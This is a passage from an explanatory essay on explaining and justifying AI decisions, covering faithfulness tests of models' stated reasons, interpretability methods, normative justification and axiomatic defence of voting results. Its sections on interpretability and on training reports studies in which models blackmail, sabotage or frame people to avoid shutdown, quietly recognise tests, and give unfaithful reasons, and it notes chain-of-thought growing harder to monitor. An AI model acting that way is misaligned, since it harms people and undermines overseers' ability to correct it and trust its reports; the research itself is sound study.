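Another approach is to change the input so that the stated reason no longer applies, and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open-weight models to choose between candidates with short profiles, and to name something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected a film, and its stated reason was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence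 with a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

In Rastogi's tests of the first three models, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the effect wasn't significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six candidates to choose from instead of four. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the fact that was said to be missing.

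*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can give counterfactuals for their own decisions. The researchers asked each model for an edit that would reverse its decision, then tried the edit. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful account should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, most of which differed in no more than two features. For each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, five other models saw its answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with its stated reasons and once without. The measure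 is

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, reasons that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the reasons contain some information about the particular model, not just about the case.

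But 5% to 15% of the stated reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without being faithful to how the model makes them. Suppose a model relies on applicants' postcodes, but the explanation cites their income. If richer people live in certain postcodes, the false explanation will still help observers predict the model's decisions.

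The studies also disagree about whether larger models are more faithful. Young found no strong relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found a clear one only in some families of models. Such disagreements are unsurprising, because researchers can't observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. Some researchers look for evidence inside the models instead.

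### Why an unfaithful reason can only justify

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) noted that people find language models' explanations of their own behavior convincing, although it was unclear whether the explanations were accurate. The two loan applications that differed only in religion show how this can happen. "The applicant's debts are too high for their income" sounds like an explanation because it states a fact about the applicant that is obviously relevant to the risk. A reader would have to see both applications to find out that it doesn't explain why the model refused one and approved the other.

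The sentence could still help justify the refusal if the bank had a reasonable cap on debt, like the 45% cap in the earlier example, and the applicant exceeded it. But that cap would also count against the approval.

Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's argument that justification is what matters. In her view, a bank with an opaque model can give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, even if it wasn't the actual reason. Babic and Cohen reply with the story of a man whose date turns him down, saying it is because he is under six feet tall. He later sees the same person with someone who is 5′8″. Telling him that height is a permissible reason for rejecting people would not help, because he wanted to know the real reason.

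Hadfield's argument works if the applicant asks whether the refusal is acceptable, and Babic and Cohen's works if the applicant asks how it came about. Lenders can't always choose which question to answer, because the American rules and the EU court's ruling in CK's case both require an account of what actually happened.

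## Interpreting what happens inside an AI model

People can more easily check how a model actually reached a decision if they can understand the model. A developer can build one simple enough for a person to follow. Otherwise, researchers have to analyze a large trained network afterwards. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt calls the first approach intrinsic interpretability and the second post hoc interpretability.

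### Models that a person can read

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. A bank could use this one:

1. If the applicant has two or more recent defaults, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if their debts exceed 45% of their income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted items. Suppose a bank gives two points for each recent default and one for an income below €1,200 a month, takes one point off for a stable job, and refuses anybody with three points or more. The applicant from the SHAP example, who has two defaults, €900 a month and a stable job, gets 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 points. With one fewer default, they would have two points and get the loan. They can work this out on paper without a surrogate, because the bank uses this same sum to make its decision.

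Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models when the stakes are high, because trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand. It gives the example of Google replacing the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Machine learning developed through tasks such as reading handwriting and placing adverts, where a single mistake does little harm. According to the paper, high-stakes decisions probably never need a black box, yet most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

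Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be very hard to find, and may not exist. They doubt it most for text and images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels is unlikely to be much use. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions like lending, because a loan application already consists of a few meaningful items. Nobody can know in advance whether a simple model will be accurate enough, but a bank can afford to build one and compare it with a complex one.

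Even readable kinds of model stop being readable when they grow. Mittelstadt argues that a person can practically understand a whole model only if it is relatively simple, with few inputs, rules and interactions. In a larger model, a person may still understand a part, such as one weight or one branch of a tree. One proposed test is whether a well-informed person could consistently predict the model's outputs. Most people could not do this for a tree with thousands of branches, even though each branch is easy to read.

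### Finding features in a large network

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each layer of the model adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use. Some of these results come from neurons, units that respond more or less strongly to the text so far.

Researchers can't interpret a network simply by labeling each neuron with a single concept, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, known as superposition, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't represent each one with a separate neuron.

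Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around the problem by training a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, their employer. In place of Haiku's neurons, the imitation has 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. (A feature in this sense is a unit inside the network, not a field of the input as in Rosenfeld and Richardson's formula.) To find out how Haiku arrived at a particular answer, they then do the following:

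1. They label the features. If the texts that activate a feature are mostly about Texas, they call it "Texas".
2. They correct the imitation for the prompt in question. Leaving out some detail, a layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + e. Here a₁ is how active feature 1 is, v₁ is the fixed list of numbers that it contributes, and e is the part of Haiku's real output that the features fail to reproduce. Nobody can interpret e, but keeping it in the sum shows how much is missing. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, without trying to interpret them.
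3. They calculate how much each active feature affected the others and the answer. This produces an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
4. They remove the points and arrows that contributed little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They go back to Haiku itself, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

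The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, and is only a hypothesis about Haiku.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training. The graph showed the two-step route, with "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

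Suppressing the "Dallas" features in Haiku weakened the "Texas" features but left a group called "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it continue with words that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and noted which features stood for California. They returned to the Dallas prompt and turned the "Texas" features down and these "California" features up, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

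This swap is better evidence than the suppressions. Almost any damage to a network can change its answer, but random damage is unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had put in. Some of their other swaps, where the new features stood for a place that isn't a US state, needed a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In another of their cases, Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and changing them there changed the rhyme. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They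 can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the other rhymes or their 30 million features didn't include any for the planned words.

Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the technique holds the early layers at fixed values and effects within those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's output.

### Labels and causes

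A feature can have the right label and still not affect the model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the color of grass and found two active features that seemed to mean "green". The same kinds of text activated both, and both directly made green-related words more likely. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

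The idle feature feeds into later features that deal with hex codes, the numbers programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether a feature's later connections help to predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature made more likely and its later connections. The connections help, but 0.457 is hardly better than guessing,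 so researchers who rely on activating texts alone will often pick the wrong feature.

The same mistake could spoil a safety audit. In one test scenario, an AI assistant that is about to be shut down has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be about desperation, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when boosted. An auditor who monitored one of the others could miss the danger.

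### Where the research stands

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes it as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

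One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers using the hint tests and edited loan applications will more often learn that a model left something out than learn what it left out.

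The translation tools start from an activation, which is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one point in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. One copy turns the activation into a description in words, and the other predicts the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out important information should get a lower reward.

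But a description could contain a false detail and still help the second copy recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, and they checked their main findings by other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

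*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a translation that is easier to check. Feng trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular pattern of numbers. Anybody can run such a text through the original model and see whether it activates the direction. The generated texts activated 89% of a set of features that Feng had kept out of the training. This test verifies what activates a direction, but the two "green" features show that it may not reveal what the direction does next.

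Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses estimates of how small changes at a layer carry through the rest of the model, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens, mostly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably detected the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example.

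Researchers at the company Goodfire think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata helped produce. A neuron that seems to do unrelated jobs has often started with one job and extended it to related cases. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

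In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

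These figures are impressive for a unit that many researchers had dismissed. But random text is an easy comparison, because most of it is unrelated to any given neuron. A small average error could also hide a large error in a rare kind of case, and refused applicants may be one. Even a good description of every neuron would not show how thousands of them combined to produce one decision.

Neurons already have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested techniques for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge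 seem to hide it instead of removing it.

### A readable rule for donated organs

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors in the right proportions, but it also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. The hospital could publish all of its code, and anyone could understand how it works.

Publishing the algorithm would not tell a patient why they didn't get an organ. Suppose the algorithm gives patients points, and a patient with 80 points loses 8 for driving a red sports car. If the organ went to someone with 75 points, the patient missed out because of the car. If it went to someone with 85, the car made no difference. The published algorithm is the same in both cases, so the patient also needs to know their own points and those of the person who got the organ.

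The patient could at least do this sum. If the hospital instead used a large network and published a list of its 30 million labelled features, the patient would not know which ones had mattered. An attribution graph would come closer to an explanation because it traces a single output, but somebody would still have to translate it into facts about the patient that the patient could check or dispute.

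Knowing how the algorithm works doesn't make the refusal acceptable either. Babic and colleagues point out that people would trust the algorithm less once they understood it. The interpretation is valuable because it exposes the rule about cars, which patients might otherwise never discover. But their objection to that rule rests on the norm that the car someone drives shouldn't affect whether they get an organ.

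## Justifying an AI system's decision by norms

A hospital has to appeal to norms to defend how it allocates organs. Babic and colleagues think such a defence matters more than an explanation. In their view, people can reasonably trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Babic and colleagues start their argument with a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. They imagine a man called John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, which is less trouble than seeing his doctor. This reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him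 without putting anybody else at risk.

An explanation has to supply motivating reasons, or whatever corresponds to them in a machine. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to supply such reasons but can't, and that a model that is both accurate and readable isn't always available. People can still work out normative reasons by moral argument, without examining the inside of the model.

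Trust doesn't require understanding either, according to Babic and colleagues. People have relied on paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. They trust such drugs because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulator cares about patients' safety. Trials could similarly show that a model for allocating kidneys predicts survival well, but not that survival should count for more than time on the waiting list, so the model also needs a justification.

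Babic and colleagues compare reviewing a model's decision to hearing an appeal. In many American appeals, the judge accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge may suspect, for example, that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor tends to favour the police, but the appeal is about the reasons in the written opinion, not the trial judge's actual motives. A footnote allows for extreme exceptions, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

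### Tom's place in the queue

In Babic and colleagues' main example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients for kidneys, and one of them, Tom, wants to know why he is 57th. They would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant, his ability to cope with surgery and his expected years of healthy life with those of the other patients. They might also insist that race must not count, whatever the consequences.

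Babic and colleagues then add that 50 of the patients are Black, in good health and aged 21 to 30, while the other 50 are White, in poor health and aged 51 to 60. The algorithm has put all the White patients first, and Tom is Black. They find it hard to see how this could be justifiable.

The hospital could defend its decision by saying that it drew lots. Babic and colleagues accept that a random process can sometimes justify an unequal result, though not usually for organs. But a fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom should ask for proof that the lottery took place. A justification based on a fair process includes an explanation of how the decision was made, and it fails if that explanation is false.

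The other defence is that the hospital treats the sickest patients first. Babic and colleagues use this norm in an example about a flu outbreak. It fits Tom's queue perfectly, but it would fit just as well if the algorithm had actually ranked the patients by race.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

The employer that rejects everyone from outside an affluent neighbourhood, supposedly to help the local economy, could be hiding its motive in the same way. Tajouri and colleagues, who devised that example, call such a justification strategic. Yet they believe that a norm can justify a decision even if it played no part in the system's design. It may do so more convincingly than the designers' own norms if more people share it.

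This gives dishonest organisations an opportunity. Zhou and Joachims observe in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* that most research on explanations assumes that designers want to reveal a system's weaknesses. An organisation facing an audit may prefer to hide them.

Babic and colleagues reply that a justification doesn't claim to report a motive, so writing it after the decision is not a flaw. They accept that people can make up false justifications, and that a justification is worse if it misleads. But even a false justification commits the decision-maker to a statement that others can check. If a hospital says that it treated the sickest flu patients, outsiders can find out whether it did. The hospital also can't quietly switch to treating the poorest patients halfway through, because it would have to explain the change.

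Suppose the hospital turned away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The justification still holds if the White patients were simply sicker, but probably not if the hospital was worse at recognising illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires examining how the hospital measured sickness, and that takes an explanation or an interpretation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues against doing without explanations on the related ground that they help to ensure that an organisation makes the right changes to a faulty decision process.

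Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an account of an automated decision can often show whether the decision is justified without being complete or fully faithful. The account needs to track how the system behaves and describe its decision roughly as people describe each other's, in terms of beliefs and goals. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by treating it as wanting to win.

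The second condition would catch many false justifications. If Tom's hospital ranks patients by race, "sickest first" will stop fitting its decisions once a queue contains very sick Black patients. If the employer's software rejects people from a poor street that is just as close as the affluent one, the employer's stated concern for the local economy doesn't fit those decisions. But if the only homes nearby are expensive, the stated norm could fit every decision and still conceal the motive. Critics would then have to argue that helping local businesses doesn't justify the effect on poorer applicants, which they can do without knowing the employer's motive.

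So a reason that played no part in a decision can show that the outcome is acceptable, but not that the decision-maker acted properly. Babic and colleagues treat the bribed judge as an extreme case, but an employer's secret wish to exclude an ethnic group is surely relevant for the same reason. They also point out that machines have no readily discernible motives, which is true of the hiring software but not of the employer who chose its rule.

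### Publishing the norms

An organisation has less room to invent a justification if it has already published its norms. Babic and colleagues cite a proposal by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò called design publicity, under which the public would learn four things about a system. For a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, these could be:

- **Its goals and limits.** The system should prevent attacks without treating groups unfairly or disrupting matches too much.
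- **How the developers turned these into numbers.** They might count admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and define fairness as equal error rates across racial and gender groups.
- **How well it performs.** This includes the error rates, the data behind them and the conditions of the test.
- **Whether it is consistent.** The stadium should prove that it applies the same model to everybody, which may be possible even if nobody can read the model.

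People can dispute each item. For example, a security expert might say that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. The published information also covers what a counterfactual leaves out, such as why a bank judges people by income at all, or how often it misjudges people in different groups.

An innocent fan whom the system turns away might accept all this and still ask for an exception. But if everybody could have one, the system would fail to achieve its goal, and if only some people could, it would be unfair. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery, but gives it to the head physician's son without drawing lots. The lottery may be a fair rule, but it can't justify that decision. On this view, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, a justified system justifies its individual decisions, including its unavoidable mistakes, as long as the organisation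 applies it consistently. That seems right for errors of prediction, but it is less convincing when the stadium has put the wrong photograph in its database, because applying a rule consistently doesn't excuse carelessness in keeping the records.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also want organisations to disclose the norms behind a system and keep records showing whether they follow those norms. They wrote two sample justifications for software that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided development. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice, which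 jobseekers could otherwise judge only from the agency's own claims.

Publishing norms doesn't settle who should choose them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify whole systems by standards that come from politics, so that citizens can hold officials responsible. One of Pamuk's cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, without showing the students any evidence. Even if it published the phrases the tool looks for, the public would still need to judge whether the government should revoke visas this way at all.

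Pamuk is wary of counterfactuals because they can give the state power over people. A parent who learns from a child-protection algorithm how to get their child back will probably follow its advice, even if the advice makes no sense to them. A justification of the whole system would give citizens something to debate together. But political agreement can't guarantee that the standards are right. Babic and colleagues note that slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

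### Answering objections

Publication informs people about a system in general, but somebody who has been refused may want to argue about their own case. Hénin and Le Métayer designed Algocate, a framework in which the person can question a decision and the organisation has to defend it by referring to a norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with an applicant who exceeds a bank's 45% cap on debt but objects that they have a new permanent job. The bank answers that the regulation behind the cap exists to stop people taking on too much debt, and that fairness requires the same limit for everybody.

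In another of their dialogues, the bank refuses an applicant because financial experts say that people with more than two recent defaults are likely to default again. The applicant explains that a short illness caused the defaults and that they have paid on time ever since. The bank concedes that the experts' generalisation may not hold here and offers to review the case. This applicant differs from the first in disputing a prediction rather than seeking an exception to a limit. Still, the first applicant deserves a better answer than the one they got, because the bank can approve the loan without an exception if the new salary brings the ratio below 45%.

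Tajouri and colleagues sort such answers into four models, which draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. Each can serve as an explanation or as a justification:

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system works | The system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that the designers actually built in | The system complies with a norm, intended or not |
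| Expressive | The values that the designers' choices really expressed | Values that the recipient shares |
| Communicative | A discussion that helps the recipient understand | A discussion that gives the recipient good reasons to accept the decision |

A bank that refuses a loan might say that it tested its model on past loans (technical), that the refusal follows lending rules (norm-oriented), or that it cares about keeping families out of debt (expressive). If the applicant doesn't share the bank's starting point, the answer probably won't convince them, just as legal arguments didn't convince rejected applicants in the French admissions system. Tajouri and colleagues recommend the communicative model when the two sides' interests diverge, because it lets each side respond to the other's arguments.

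The expressive model is the easiest to abuse, because the bank gains by professing whatever values the applicant holds. The communicative model offers some protection, but only if the applicant can find out the facts. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that the AI system penalises them for their postcode can't ask the bank to defend that.

### Langley's hypothesis

In all these methods, people choose the norms and take responsibility for the justification. Babic and colleagues want people to keep this role because a machine can collect facts, but facts alone don't determine which ethical principle should come first. Muralidharan and Savulescu ask more of the algorithm, defining justifiability as its ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

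Langley proposes a way to build a machine that justifies its own actions. The hypothesis is that any system that can explain its activities and follow norms will also be able to justify itself, without further machinery. It assumes that a designer can treat norms as extra goals. A self-driving car, for instance, might have the goals of reaching the hospital quickly, obeying traffic laws and saving its passenger's life. The car would then:

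1. compare possible plans by how well each one serves these goals;
2. store the alternatives and its reasons for choosing between them;
3. find the relevant part of this record when somebody asks about the trip;
4. put that part into words.

The car needs these steps to explain any choice. If saving a life outweighed a traffic law in step 1, the record already contains the justification. This also guards against made-up reasons, since the car can only report norms it used.

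Langley stresses that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the definitions and could be false. Norms may need richer explanations than ordinary goals do, or raise questions that can't be answered from a record of plans. A car would be a counterexample if its designers made it treat a red light as a wall. It would obey the law, and could truthfully explain that it stopped because the way was blocked. But it couldn't say that the law required it to stop, because it would have no representation of the law.

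Langley proposes a test in the form of a lesion study, which compares a system's behaviour with and without some of its parts. Researchers would extend an existing agent in two ways, once to explain its actions and once to follow norms. After showing that each extension works, they would combine them and see whether the agent could give acceptable justifications. If it couldn't, they would look for what was missing. Langley suggests using a simulated city with traffic signals, pedestrians and other cars, where laws, customs and moral principles can conflict. *Generating justifications for norm-related agent decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019) addresses a closely related problem.

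Even a successful test would not show that the norms were good, because an agent that follows a discriminatory custom could give an accurate account of doing so.

### Teaching a language model reasons

Developers have to instil norms in a language model through training, because the model doesn't keep a list of goals that a designer can add norms to. They can train it on examples of good behaviour, on the reasons for that behaviour, or on both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares these approaches at Anthropic. Its tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases on average.

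The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI assistant resisted the temptation, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also discussed its values and obligations. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

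A different training set, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

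Other training texts contained no assistant answers for the model to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

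This is good evidence that training on reasons can make a model follow norms more reliably. But the rewritten responses may have been better in other ways too, so the reasons themselves may not explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

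The results provide much less evidence about whether a model's justifications are true. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the account that the model gives the user, not its internal reasoning. They counted how often the model misbehaved, not how often its stated reasons were the real ones. Models that chose blackmail could also cite norms. One admitted that using a man's affair against him was ethically doubtful, but argued that its main duty was to serve American interests and that a shutdown would prevent this. After the training on advice, a model in the same scenario rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. Its argument is much better, but isn't necessarily a more faithful account of why it made that decision.

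Another reason for caution is that a model's statement of its values may depend on whether the question makes it speak as Claude. When the researchers asked a trained model what it believed, its answers differed from those it gave when they asked what Claude believed. They found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Researchers could adapt Langley's test to language models by training two copies of a model on conflicting norms and giving both the same dilemmas. If the copies chose differently, researchers could check whether each one cited the norm that only it had learned. A copy that acted on its own norm but gave the other copy's reasons would be following a norm without being able to justify its decision truthfully.

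## Justifying a collective decision from axioms

Unlike the developers of a language model, the designer of a voting rule can state norms directly as axioms, and anyone can then check whether a particular result follows from them. If it does, people who accept the axioms have to accept the result, even if they dislike the winner.

Economists have mostly used axioms to choose a voting rule before anybody votes. They might prove that only one rule satisfies a certain list of axioms and recommend that rule for that reason. Nardi (2021), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, points out that such a proof won't help most voters, because they would need mathematical training to follow it and because it covers every possible set of ballots without showing why a particular candidate won. Endriss (2024), in the lecture slides *Explainability in Social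 Choice*, adds that few such theorems exist and that some rely on unattractive axioms.

### From choosing rules to defending results

In *Arguing about Voting Rules*, Cailloux and Endriss (2016) proposed applying axioms to one election at a time. In their first example, two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, and a third ranks them c, b, a. The Borda count elects a, with four points to three for b and two for c. The veto rule instead elects b, because it picks the candidate with the fewest last places and no voter ranks b last.

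To defend a, they imagine a program that puts three questions to a sceptic:

1. If only the first voter had voted, should a have won?
2. If only the other two had voted, with their exactly opposite rankings, should there have been a three-way tie?
3. When the two groups vote together, should the first voter's ballot break that tie?

A sceptic who answers yes each time has agreed that a should win, without needing to learn what an axiom is. The program can try a different argument if the sceptic objects to a step, and it could also argue for b.

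Procaccia (2019) argued in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* that the central role of axioms in real applications should be to help explain outcomes to participants. Procaccia, who had practical experience with both fair division and voting, thought that fair division had succeeded in this respect and voting had fallen short. Nardi gives an example of each. Spliddit, a website for dividing things such as rent, explained to users why its proposed division was the only one that met certain fairness requirements. RoboVote, a website for group votes, gave much more obscure explanations, and several users wrote in to ask for better ones.

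Cailloux and Endriss's logical language could express arguments for any outcome, but their algorithm could construct arguments only for winners under the Borda count. Boixel and Endriss (2020) removed this restriction in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. They defined what it means to justify an outcome from any set of axioms and wrote a program that searches for such justifications.

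### The definition

A profile is the complete set of ballots, each of which ranks all the candidates. An outcome is the set of winners, which has more than one member if there is a tie. Boixel and Endriss work with seven axioms:

- **Anonymity.** If voters exchange ballots with each other, the outcome stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If two candidates swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the outcome.
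- **Pareto principle.** A candidate can't win if every voter prefers the same other candidate.
- **Condorcet principle.** A candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority comparison is the only winner.
- **Reinforcement.** If two separate groups would elect some of the same candidates, then together they elect exactly those candidates.
- **Cancellation.** If every head-to-head comparison is a tie, all the candidates win.
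- **Faithfulness.** If only one person votes, that person's favourite wins. (This has nothing to do with the faithfulness of an account.)

An instance of an axiom is its application to particular ballots and candidates. One instance of the Pareto principle is that c must not win if the two ballots are a, b, c and b, a, c.

A justification consists of a normative basis, which is a set of axioms, and a set of instances that together force the outcome. Boixel and Endriss call this second part the "explanation", but it derives the outcome from norms and doesn't describe how anybody counted the votes. Let N be the basis, E the set of instances, R the profile and X the outcome. The pair (N, E) justifies X if it meets four conditions:

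1. **Explanatoriness.** F(R) = X for every voting rule F that satisfies E, and this is no longer true if any instance is missing from E.
2. **Relevance.** Every instance in E is an instance of some axiom in N.
3. **Adequacy.** Every axiom in N is on a list of axioms that the audience accepts.
4. **Nontriviality.** At least one voting rule satisfies all the axioms in N.

Without the fourth condition, a basis could contradict itself, and any outcome would then follow from it. The axioms in Arrow's theorem fail this condition because no rule can satisfy them all.

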